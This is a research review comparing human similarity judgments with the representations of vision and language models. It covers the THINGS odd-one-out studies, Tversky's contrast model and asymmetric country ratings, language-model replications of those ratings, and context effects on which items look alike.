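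If we replace the banana with a tennis ball that has a weight of 1 for roundness and 2 for sport, the orange and the basketball still have a similarity of 1.5, but the two balls have a similarity of 5. The chance that people pair the orange with the basketball then drops from 35% to 3%. The method allows only this kind of context effect. The third object can form a more similar pair with one of the others, but it cannot change how much people care about colour or shape. This restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on this test, since Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the VICE dimensions predict 64% of choices, about three points below the ceiling.

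Banning negative numbers makes the dimensions nameable. Rotating all the lists together leaves every inner product unchanged, so without some constraint the axes could point anywhere, and a single dimension might mix food with metal. The product of two negative numbers is also positive, so allowing them would let two objects count as similar because both lack something, as a basketball and a candelabra would because neither is an animal.

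### Bigger and more accurate networks were not closer to people

In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the test to find out which properties of a vision model bring its choices closer to people's. They worked out each model's answers from the cosine similarities between its embeddings. The models included many ImageNet classifiers, self-supervised networks (which learn from images without labels), and three models trained on images with text: CLIP, ALIGN and BASIC. The newest model is from 2022, so the results describe models at least four years old.

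Models' accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted how often they agreed with people's odd-one-out choices (the correlation was 0.099). It did predict their accuracy on another set of triplets, whose correct answers came from the fixed category groupings of the CIFAR-100 image collection.

The researchers then varied one factor at a time. Networks of different designs with the same training objective agreed with people about equally well, even though their ImageNet accuracies differed considerably. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. Larger and more varied training data improved agreement, as did learning from images paired with text. Making an ImageNet model larger improved its accuracy but didn't consistently bring its choices closer to people's.

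A linear transformation of the embeddings, fitted to some of the human choices, raised agreement on images not used in the fitting and on two datasets from arrangement tasks. This transformation is a more flexible form of the reweighting that worked for Peterson and colleagues, and the result supports the same conclusion. The human dimensions for food and animals were easy to find in the networks, but those for royal and sports-related objects were not.

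### Same choices, different reasons

A single agreement score doesn't show which properties a network weighs too heavily. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, to simulate 20 million odd-one-out choices on 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then learned dimensions from these choices in the same way as from the human ones. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

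Two raters sorted the dimensions into semantic (what a thing is or does), visual (how it looks) and mixed, without knowing which came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same pattern. CLIP also leaned towards visual dimensions, but less strongly.

Some of the network's dimensions correlated closely with human ones, at up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the images that scored high for people and low for the network, and the reverse. Some pictures of animals scored low on the network's "animal" dimension, while some cages, wire mesh and natural objects scored high. A person who looked only at the highest-scoring images would have taken it for an animal dimension.

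They also measured how much each dimension contributed to a choice by deleting it and recalculating the probabilities. In the worked triplet, deleting "food-related" cuts the chance of choosing the basketball from 57% to 15%, so food is the main reason for that choice. By this measure, people and VGG-16 often made the same choice for different reasons. This matters for predicting generalization, since a network that pairs two animals because both have fur may behave quite differently from people on a hairless cat or a fur coat.

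The task may partly explain the contrast. People can take their time over a triplet and think about what the objects are for, which encourages semantic answers. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues leave open whether people rely on visual properties when they only have to recognize an object, which is the task VGG-16 was trained on.

Other researchers have used the human dimensions to improve networks' predictions of similarity. They fitted regressions from the features of 53 networks to the 49 dimensions, then calculated similarities from the predicted values. For the best networks, all CLIP variants, these similarities correlated at about 0.89 with those calculated from the human dimensions themselves. On new sets of varied pictures, the best single network reached a correlation of 0.86. But on sets each limited to one category, including Peterson and colleagues' animal and furniture sets,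 no correlation exceeded about 0.54.

The drop results from how the test samples objects. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only one random triplet in a thousand would consist of three animals. Nearly all the choices therefore involve broad differences, such as an animal against two tools, and provide little information about which objects within a category are most alike.

### Matching single objects without their names

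Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested the finer level directly. They tried to match 1,854 objects in human psychological space to the same objects in a model's embedding, using only the distances within each space. Their algorithm looks for a pairing in which any two objects are about as far apart in one space as their partners are in the other. In the same way, someone with two maps of the same towns, one of them without names, could work out which dot is which town if the distances on the two maps agreed well enough.

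They tested 24 trained networks and three untrained ones. None of the trained networks is newer than 2023.

| Training | Ordinary correlation with people | Single objects matched | Category matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with text (best CLIP models) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Labelled images (best models) | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone (contrastive models) | about 0.4 | chance | chance |

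Chance is about 0.05% for single objects and 15% for categories. The ordinary comparison assumes that the model's dog corresponds to the human dog. Under that assumption, networks trained on images alone did as well as networks trained on labels, but without it they did worse. A separate analysis found that the image-only networks did group objects into recognizably human categories, so they mainly lacked the finer arrangement of objects.

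A failure to match is weaker evidence than a success, because the algorithm can return a poor pairing when a better one exists. Several CLIP models also stayed near chance, and the three that did best were all trained on smaller datasets than other CLIP models of the same design. When Takahashi and colleagues instead picked each model's most accurate pairing out of 500 attempts, most models trained with labels or text reached about 10%, while the best image-only model reached 1.46%. This selection requires knowing the right answers, but every model had the same advantage, and the gap between image-only models and most of the others remained.

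### The dimensions that 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked whether the human-like parts of a network are also the parts it shares with other networks. They took 162 vision models, most of them from a comparison published in 2024, and broke each model's similarity table for 22,248 THINGS photographs into 50 non-negative dimensions. They matched each dimension with the most similar dimension in every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with those matches, corrected for chance. The highest universality score was 0.54 out of 1.

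People found no common theme in the images for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had at least some semantic content. Models with more universal dimensions also agreed better with people on the odd-one-out task (correlation 0.76). Within a model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37%. The difference is reliable, but 42% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

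The researchers conclude that neither a network's design, nor its objective, nor its training data accounts for universality. This appears to conflict with the 2023 finding that objective and data affect agreement with people. But some of the comparisons were very small, and the objective probably does matter. One comparison covered nine models trained with text, without it, or with both, and the estimated effect of the objective was large (38% of the variance) but not statistically significant. Among 23 networks that differed only in their training task, the task had a clear effect, and training on object and scene recognition gave the most universal dimensions.

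In a more direct test, adjusting nine models to human similarity judgments raised universality in eight of them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues caution that their 162 models were mostly built for tasks people find useful. The shared dimensions may therefore reflect those tasks as well as the structure of the visual world.

### Language models take the test

Language models can take the same test in words. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2025) collected odd-one-out choices on the 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, a text model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. Both models are about three years old. The paper derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices, many of them easy to name, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The resulting spaces resembled the human one, as well as patterns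 of activity in brain areas that respond to faces and to places.

The 66 dimensions found for each model are not evidence that the models resemble humans, because the count depends on the method. The dimensions' readable names are only modest evidence, given what VGG-16's "animal" dimension contained. Agreement between whole spaces is better evidence, though it too can come largely from broad categories.

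Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, measured agreement with individual human choices. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024 trained only on text, descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and had it name the object. They used the model's internal state as it named each object as that object's embedding. Odd-one-out answers based on these embeddings matched 52.4% of human choices, although the people had seen photographs and the model had not. The table compares this with other results on the same task.

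| Source of the similarities | Human choices matched | Distance covered from guessing to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| VICE dimensions, learned from the choices | 64% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 56% |
| Word embeddings with one entry per meaning | 49.7% | 48% |
| FastText word embeddings | 43.5% | 30% |
| Vision models, more universal dimensions | 42% | 26% |
| Vision models, less universal dimensions | 37% | 11% |

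FastText, a simple method that represents words based on the words that appear near them, still beats the more universal half of the average vision model. Llama 3 beats the embeddings with one entry per meaning by a comparatively small margin. Fairly simple word statistics therefore seem to provide much of what a language model needs for this test.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models to find out which ingredients make a language model's similarity judgments more human-like. The models have 100 million to 42 billion parameters and come from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Most are now more than a year old. The researchers chose 128 of the THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" They built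 a 30-dimensional space from the answers, rotated and rescaled it to fit the human space, and measured how much of the human variation it explained.

Instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) was the strongest predictor of agreement with human judgments. Wider internal layers also predicted better agreement. Model size and the amount of training data each predicted better agreement on their own, but not reliably after adjusting for the other factors. Models trained on images as well as text agreed no better, and slightly worse after the same adjustment, though the sample contained few such models. These results are correlational, and the factors overlap. For example, more attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another) predicted better agreement on their own but worse agreement after adjustment.

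Instruction tuning may increase agreement with people simply by helping models answer in the required format. A model without it may represent a lion as more similar to a tiger than to a banjo, but still give badly formed or erratic answers, which would produce a poor similarity space. Consistent with this explanation, agreement with people correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of instruction following. Studdiford and colleagues used the models' answers because there is no agreed way to find comparable embeddings inside such different models, so their experiment cannot distinguish better answering from a change in the models' underlying representations.

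They also found better agreement within categories such as furniture and containers than within animals and food. This is compatible with the finding that the vision models of 2023 represented food and animals best, because telling animals from everything else is easier than arranging the animals among themselves as people do.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 30 language models that accept images and 15 vision networks on 500 THINGS triplets. The best, GPT-5.5, picked people's most common answer 56.2% of the time. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, scored 54.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%, CLIP 49.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 47.6%. Always choosing the first object would have scored 39%. GPT-5.4, from 2026, did no better than that, and it agreed with people less than several open models with much lower scores on a standard reasoning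 benchmark.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Llama 3's 52.4%, because Athreya and Malladi scored models against the most common human answer, which people themselves repeat 86.3% of the time, while the 67% ceiling applies to individual answers. GPT-5.5 may therefore be no closer to people than Llama 3. The results also depend on more than similarity. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 53.8%, nearly 15 points above GPT-5.4, and the sampling error is only about four points. Two such closely related models seem unlikely to differ that much in what they treat as alike. Differences in how they read the numbered picture, or in how long they reason before answering, could explain part of the gap.

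### Whose similarity is it?

The THINGS dimensions describe an average over thousands of people. In the worked triplet, 57% chose the basketball and 35% the banana. Perhaps everyone wavers between the two, or most people consistently go by what things are for and a large minority by shape. Pooled choices look the same either way. If people do differ consistently, a model that learned each person's habits could exceed the 67% noise ceiling, which applies only to models that don't know who is answering.

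Pooling can produce patterns that no individual shows. Suppose three people rank three pictures by closeness to a reference picture, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A ahead of B, two put B ahead of C, and two put C ahead of A. The majority rankings form a cycle, although each person is consistent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examined judgments of distorted photographs, with 40 answers per comparison, and found that differences between consistent individuals may be enough to explain such cycles. THINGS, by contrast, has only one answer for most triplets. But each THINGS participant made about 380 choices on average, which might be enough to estimate how heavily that person weighs a few of the dimensions.

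Culture is harder to deal with because the list of objects comes from English nouns, and the early choices came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American crowdsourcing site. These data can't show whether people elsewhere would pair a tomato with milk. High agreement with THINGS means agreement with this group, which is easier to reach for a model trained mostly on English text.

The other difficulty is that the models may have learned the answers from people. People often write that oranges are fruit and basketballs are for sport, so Llama 3 did not need to discover that oranges go with bananas. Vision models have the same problem, since people wrote CLIP's captions and chose ImageNet's categories. The THINGS choices and the names of the dimensions are also public, so recent language models may have seen them in training.

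The origin of a model's similarities may not matter much for predicting what the model will do. A model that learned from books that whales are mammals can extend facts from dogs to whales just as well as one that worked it out. The origin matters more for objects that nobody has written about, where categories learned from text don't help. It also matters for the claim that any capable system will converge on human concepts. Ramidi and Scharp (*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026) accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure, but point out that all the systems' data come from human activity on Earth. Networks that learn from images alone come closest to a test without human descriptions, although people still took the photographs. In the experiment by Takahashi and colleagues, those networks recovered the broad human categories but almost none of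 the detail.

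## Whether the order of comparison changes a rating: country pairs

Cosine similarity, like distance on a map, is the same in both directions. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that people's similarity judgments depend on the order of comparison. If people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, cosine similarity can't match both ratings.

### Three axioms of distance

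A distance must satisfy the three metric axioms. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned whether each one describes human similarity judgments.

Minimality requires that everything be at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else. All things should then be equally similar to themselves. But when people judge whether two identical items are the same, they are right more often for some items than for others. In some recognition experiments, people identify an item as a particular other item more often than as itself.

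Symmetry requires that the distance from a to b equal the distance from b to a. Tversky's evidence against symmetry includes the country ratings described below and the way people talk. For example, we say that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely that a circle is like an ellipse.

The triangle inequality requires that the distance from a to c be no greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky adapted his counterexample from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky acknowledged that this is the weakest of the three cases, because ratings don't determine the size of a distance. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 break the rule, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfies it without changing the order of the pairs.

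The usual measures for neural networks don't satisfy all the axioms either. In the earlier example, the cosine distances are 0.04 for cat and dog, 0.52 for cat and car, and 0.64 for dog and car. Going from dog to car through cat gives a total of 0.56, which is shorter than the direct distance and so breaks the triangle inequality. The inner product can break minimality, because a vector can have a larger inner product with a longer vector than with itself. Symmetry is the only axiom that both measures always satisfy, so it is the clearest test of whether people's judgments differ in kind from a network's embeddings.

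### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to represent each thing as a set of features instead of a point. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ × f(features of both) − α × f(features of a alone) − β × f(features of b alone)

The function f measures how salient a set of features is. In the simplest case, it counts them. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and can change with the task. Tversky assumed that someone who judges how similar a is to b concentrates on a, the subject of the comparison, so that α is greater than β.

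The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a person thinks of 6 features that North Korea and China share, 2 that only North Korea has and 8 that only China has. Let θ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.2.

- North Korea to China: 6 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.4
- China to North Korea: 6 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

China has more features of its own, and they reduce the similarity more when China is the subject. The gap between the two directions is (α − β) times the difference in the number of unshared features, or 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. There is no gap if the two countries have the same number of unshared features or if α equals β. Tversky expected α and β to be equal when the question has no direction, as when people rate how similar a and b are "to each other".

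With so many free numbers, the model could fit almost any pair of ratings. A deeper problem, according to the critique *On the similarity of features*, is that people pick out features partly by noticing which things are similar, so features can't be defined beforehand and then used to explain similarity. Tversky partly addressed this by having 40 people list the features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of unshared ones.

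Apart from order effects, the model also predicts that a pair with many shared and many unshared features could seem both more similar and more different than another pair, if people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. *Studies of Similarity* (Tversky and Gati, 1978) tested this on 20 sets of two pairs of countries. About 67% of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, while 70% of another group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair. If one judgment were the reverse of the other, the two percentages would add up to 100, but their sum averaged 113.5 over all 20 sets.

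Asymmetric ratings don't force us to give up maps altogether, though. If f is additive, the contrast model can be rewritten as

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) × f(features of both) − α × f(all features of a) − β × f(all features of b)

The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on only one item. A symmetric similarity plus one number per item, its overall salience, can therefore produce the same asymmetry. Nosofsky later described many asymmetries this way, as a bias attached to each item, much like the response bias in the similarity-choice rule. The rewritten formula also implies that the gaps add up, which can be checked. If a's gap with b is 1 point and b's gap with c is 1 point in the same direction, a's gap with c must be 2 points.

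### What people did with the 21 pairs

Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs in which one country was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. For each pair, they first asked 69 Israeli students which of two sentences they would rather use. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, and in each pair most students put the more prominent country second.

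Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same country pairs from 1 to 20, with the countries in opposite orders. Each list put the prominent country first about half the time. Ratings were on average 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was larger for North Korea and China, about 1.1 points (roughly 14.2 against 13.1). At least four pairs, including Japan and the Philippines, showed the opposite pattern. When two further groups of 23 rated how different the countries were, the asymmetry reversed as predicted, with an average gap of 0.63 points.

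People very strongly prefer one sentence over the other, but the effect on ratings is about 2% of the scale and has been hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 American students rate 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals from 1 to 9. For countries, the averages in the two directions were 5.48 and 5.39, and the five pairs taken from Tversky's list showed no asymmetry either. An effect of the original size would be only about 0.18 points on this scale, so an experiment with 84 students could have missed it. But a second experiment, with 261 students and 30 varied pairs such as zebra and skunk, also found no reliable effect, and the small average differences in similarity ratings were opposite to the predicted direction.

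The students in the second experiment did take the order into account when Aguilar and Medin asked them to list features. They listed more distinctive features for the subject of the comparison than for the referent, as the contrast model would suggest, but their ratings didn't reflect this difference. The items were a weaker test than countries, however, because people agreed much less about which one was more prominent.

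Aguilar and Medin finally obtained the asymmetry by having the same people rate both orders, one immediately after the other. The average rating was 4.22 when the prominent item came second and 3.97 when it came first. Seeing both orders may have drawn participants' attention to a real difference or led them to guess that the order was supposed to matter.

Other researchers have found asymmetric ratings with other kinds of item. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli*, Polk, Behensky and colleagues (2002) produced them by changing how often people saw each stimulus. This is better evidence about the cause than choosing countries that already differ in many ways. The human effect is probably real, but it is small and depends on how the experimenter asks the question, which makes it a difficult standard for a model.

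### Eight language models rate the countries

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to rate the 21 pairs on a scale from 0 to 20: Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words), for a total of 96 settings.

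A setting had to meet two criteria. First, its ratings had to be significantly higher, at the 5% level, when the less prominent country came first. Second, when a single prompt asked for both orders, the ratings could not differ significantly between them. The second criterion rests on the assumption that most people who saw both orders would give the same rating twice.

The text of the paper counts nine settings that met both criteria, but its table lists eight:

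| Model | Wording | Temperature | p-value for order | Both orders in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.035 | identical |
| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 0.5 | 0.036 | p = 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | degree to which A is similar to B | 1.5 | 0.034 | p = 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B? | 0.001 | 0.022 | identical |
| Llama 3 8B | is A similar to B? | 0.5 | 0.018 | identical |
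| Llama 2 70B | how similar are A and B? | 0.5 | 0.017 | p = 0.051 |
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B? | 1.0 | 0.024 | p = 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | how similar are A and B? | 1.5 | 0.046 | p = 0.39 |

Uprety and colleagues conclude that most settings show no significant asymmetry, but that GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B match people in some of them. Even those matches are doubtful, because about five of 96 tests would be significant at the 5% level if order made no difference to any model. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be significant 11% of the time, and nine or more 5% of the time, so the discrepancy between the text and the table matters. The lowest p-value in the table, 0.017, is also unremarkable, since at least one of 96 independent tests would produce a value that low about four times in five even if order had no effect.

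The tests aren't independent, which makes a cluster of chance results more likely. All of them use the same 21 pairs, and six of the eight rows come from three models, each appearing with one wording at two temperatures. However, the table may understate how often order mattered, because it leaves out any setting that had a significant order effect but failed the second criterion.

The equivalent test on Tversky and Gati's student data, across the same number of pairs, gave a t-statistic of 2.92. If the models had an asymmetry as consistent as the students', nearly nine in ten settings should have passed the first criterion. The table includes only one of GPT-4's 12 settings.

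The criteria are also questionable. Three of the eight rows use the wording "how similar are A and B?", which makes neither country the subject, so the contrast model gives little reason to expect an asymmetry there. Aguilar and Medin's last experiment contradicts the assumption behind the second criterion. Their participants showed the asymmetry only when they rated both orders in succession, so a model that behaved like them would have failed. The first criterion is one-sided, so it can't detect a model that consistently gives the higher rating when the prominent country comes first.

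These models are at least two years old, and no one seems to have published a repetition of the country study on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on other tasks suggests that a repetition would need careful controls, because an order effect in a model is not necessarily the same as the human one. Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the position of evidence in a prompt affects many models differently from people, and newer models more strongly than their predecessors. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a small order effect in GPT-4o, but none in people or Claude, in an experiment on judgments involving gender.

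Repeated answers from one model are also a poor substitute for answers from a group of people. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders. Under one framing, the model put nearly all its probability on a single answer for 17 of 18 pairs, so there was hardly any variation to compare with that among people. Swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" changed some of the results.

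A better repetition would fix one directional wording in advance, test for differences in either direction, and use many new pairs, since a recent model's training data probably includes descriptions of Tversky's work that mention North Korea and China. It could also check whether the gap between the two orders grows with the difference in prominence, and whether the gaps for countries A and B and for B and C sum to the gap for A and C, as the contrast model requires when f is additive.

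### Embeddings, prompts and a layer built on the contrast model

If a network turns "China" and "North Korea" each into one fixed list of numbers, the cosine similarity between the lists must be the same whichever country comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't change the result.

When prompted to compare two countries, a language model can give different ratings depending on their order, even if the cosine similarity of their separate word embeddings is symmetric. Most language models process text from left to right, and their internal representation of each word depends on the words before it. "China" therefore has a different representation at the start of a comparison than it does after "North Korea", and the final ratings can differ too. Similarly, people might give asymmetric ratings by combining a symmetric psychological space with a bias towards prominent items. So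 an experiment on embeddings alone can't show whether a language model has the human asymmetry.

Another possibility is to build the asymmetry into the network. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) designed a layer that computes the contrast model. The layer learns a bank of features, each a list of numbers as long as an embedding. An item has a feature if the inner product of its embedding and the feature is positive, and a larger product means it has the feature more strongly. The layer adds up the shared and unshared features of an input and a learned prototype, such as a typical cardinal, and combines the totals using learned values of θ, α and β. Ordinary layers instead compare the input with each prototype by inner product.

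The new layer can compute some things that a single ordinary layer can't, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. In the constructed solution, an input with one switch on has one feature, and an input with both or neither on has none. The "yes" prototype has two features and the "no" prototype has none. An input with one switch on shares a feature with "yes", and an input with no features matches "no" best.

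Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-50 and trained it to tell bird species apart. They also put the new layers into GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary layer | Tversky layer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, only the last layer trained | 36.0% correct | 44.9% correct |
| Birds, whole pretrained network trained | 83.6% correct | 83.7% correct |
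| Birds, whole network trained from scratch | 61.3% correct | 65.7% correct |
| GPT-2 from scratch, shared word vectors | perplexity 136.0 | perplexity 125.9 |
| GPT-2 pretrained, shared word vectors | perplexity 20.0 | perplexity 20.5 |

"Shared word vectors" means that the model uses the same lists of numbers to read words and to predict them. The version trained from scratch with shared vectors also had 35% fewer parameters than the ordinary GPT-2. The advantage nearly vanished when the whole pretrained image network could adapt, and the pretrained language model with shared vectors got slightly worse. The comparison for the pretrained language model is a little unfair to the new layer, because it started from random values while the ordinary layer started from trained ones. In the bird tests, by contrast, the new layer had extra parameters.

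After training, α was greater than β, which Doumbouya and colleagues take as agreement with Tversky's theory. But in a classifier, a large α may simply mean that matching the input's features is useful. The total strength of an input's features is the same whichever prototype it is compared with, so penalizing the unmatched features has the same effect on the choice of prototype as rewarding the matched ones. The experiments measured accuracy and perplexity, not agreement with human similarity ratings, so they don't show that the layer brings a network's similarities closer to people's.

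### Should a model reproduce the asymmetry?

Whether a model's similarity ratings should change with the order of comparison depends on what the model is for. Uprety and colleagues give the example of customers asking a shopping assistant whether one phone is similar to another. Two customers who name the phones in opposite orders should get the same answer. But a model meant to stand in for people in a psychology experiment should reproduce the human asymmetry, including its small size and its sensitivity to the method.

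Asymmetry in similarity ratings isn't obviously a mistake. Ku and colleagues recommend testing language models against formal axioms, and report that GPT-4's probability judgments violate the rules of probability much as people's do. Those violations are errors, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. No such rule requires a to be as similar to b as b is to a, particularly if the two questions mean different things. In Tversky's example, "a man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that a tree has a life history. A language model that treated these sentences as equivalent would misunderstand ordinary language, whatever ratings it gave for countries. Asking a model to choose between sentences, as in the task where 66 of 69 students agreed, would therefore be a better first test than looking for a difference of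 0.42 on a 20-point scale.

The important question for generalization is whether people extend facts more readily in one direction than in the other, and whether models do so for the same pairs. Marjieh and colleagues' experiment with the fictitious enzyme could help answer this for people, because they collected judgments in both directions before combining them. Asking a model the same questions in both directions would test for the asymmetry in its inferences about the animals, as well as in its similarity ratings.

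## Whether surrounding images change which things look alike

Tversky argued that replacing one item in a set can change which of the others look alike to people, but the cosine similarity of two embeddings does not depend on the other items.

### Frowning and smiling faces

In the simplest test, Tversky showed people a drawing of a neutral face above three other faces and asked which of the three was most similar to it. Everyone saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face among the three. The third was a second smiling face for one group of 50 people and a second frowning face for another group of 50.

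| Third option | Chose the original frowning face | Chose the original smiling face | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second smiling face | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Second frowning face | 12% | 80% | 8% |

Tversky's explanation, the diagnosticity principle, is that people sort the items they see into groups and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Other participants divided the same sets of faces into pairs. They usually paired the two smiling faces in the first set, leaving the neutral face with the frowning one, and the two frowning faces in the second, leaving the neutral face with the smiling one. In the contrast model, changing the context changes f, the salience of the features.

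The result was similar for countries. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% of people chose Sweden as most similar to Austria and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Across 20 such pairs of sets, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

These shifts could happen without anyone's sense of similarity changing. Suppose some people always think Austria is most like the Nordic countries, and the rest always think it is most like its eastern neighbours. Adding Norway would split the first group's choices between Sweden and Norway. Together, those two countries got 40%, so this split would explain all but 9 of the 35 percentage points that Sweden lost. For the faces, the same calculation leaves 24 of the 32 points that the frowning face lost unexplained.

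Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with larger groups and also had people rank all three options. Someone who switches from Sweden to Norway will still rank Sweden above Hungary, so vote splitting can't affect the order of those two. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, and positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted.

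| Experiment | Average shift in first choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | −3 | −3 |
| Faces, American online workers | 18 | 18 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 8 | −1 |
| Countries, American online workers | 4 | 1 |

For countries, the effect on first choices was probably just vote splitting. For faces, one group showed a clear effect and the other showed none. Evers and Lakens suggest that the effect, if it exists, may require features that people can see directly.

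Tversky's one other piece of evidence came from ratings, so vote splitting can't explain it. People rated pairs of neighbouring countries as more similar, on average, when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent. The diagnosticity principle predicts this, because "European" separates the items only in a mixed list. But the result (t = 2.11 with 15 degrees of freedom) is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. So if a model lacks the diagnosticity effect, it isn't clear that the model differs from people.

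### Stretching the map

Nosofsky kept the map and let attention change its shape. Each dimension gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the distance between items i and j on a two-dimensional map is

d(i, j) = √[w₁ × (difference on dimension 1)² + w₂ × (difference on dimension 2)²]

Paying attention to one dimension stretches it and shrinks the other, so differences along the attended dimension count for more. Suppose the first dimension is how strongly a picture suggests animals and the second is how strongly it suggests vehicles. A horse-drawn cart is at (6, 8), a dog at (10, 0) and a canoe at (0, 10).

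| Weight on animals | Weight on vehicles | Cart to dog | Cart to canoe | Nearer to the cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.5 | canoe |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | dog |

The nearer neighbour changes once the weight on animals passes 0.75, even though the three pictures keep the same positions. The model behind the THINGS dimensions has no such weights, so it can't produce this change.

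Attention weights can also reproduce Tversky's result with the faces, as long as smiling and frowning are separate dimensions. If they were opposite ends of one scale, with the neutral face in the middle, changing the weight would stretch the neutral face's distances to the other two equally, so neither would become nearer to it.

The best evidence for the weights comes from category learning. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky built a map of 16 simple items from the confusions people made when identifying them. He then used the map to predict how people would categorize the same items in four tasks. The predictions were accurate only if attention changed the similarities from task to task. So a map built from confusions can predict generalization if its dimensions can be reweighted for each task. This reweighting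 makes the model harder to refute, though a two-dimensional map leaves only one weight free.

### Two out of eight

To test context effects in vision models, researchers need many judgments of ordinary photographs. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) provides them for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. On each trial, a participant saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the most similar one, then the second most similar. In one example, the central image showed beer bottles, and the participant picked a plastic water bottle and then a moka pot. The dataset has 384,277 trials from 5,572 people.

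Nine images drawn at random would mostly be unrelated, like a fire truck, a banana and a squid, and people's answers would be close to arbitrary. Roads and Love therefore built a map from the answers so far and used it to choose the trials likely to be most informative. In most of these trials, all eight options came from the 500 images nearest to the central one on the map. Others mixed two near neighbours with six images from farther away, to catch any images that were misplaced on the map. Some trials included a mirror image of the central picture to check that people were paying attention.

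Each trial implies 13 comparisons, because the participant's first choice counts as more similar to the central image than seven others, and the second choice as more similar than six. Roads and Love measured how often a network's cosine similarities to the central image ranked the two images in a comparison the same way the participant did. Random guessing would get 50% right. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 tied for the best of 12 networks at 75.2%, and newer classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy did no better. A map fitted to the judgments got 80.7%.

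### A similarity that depends on a context image

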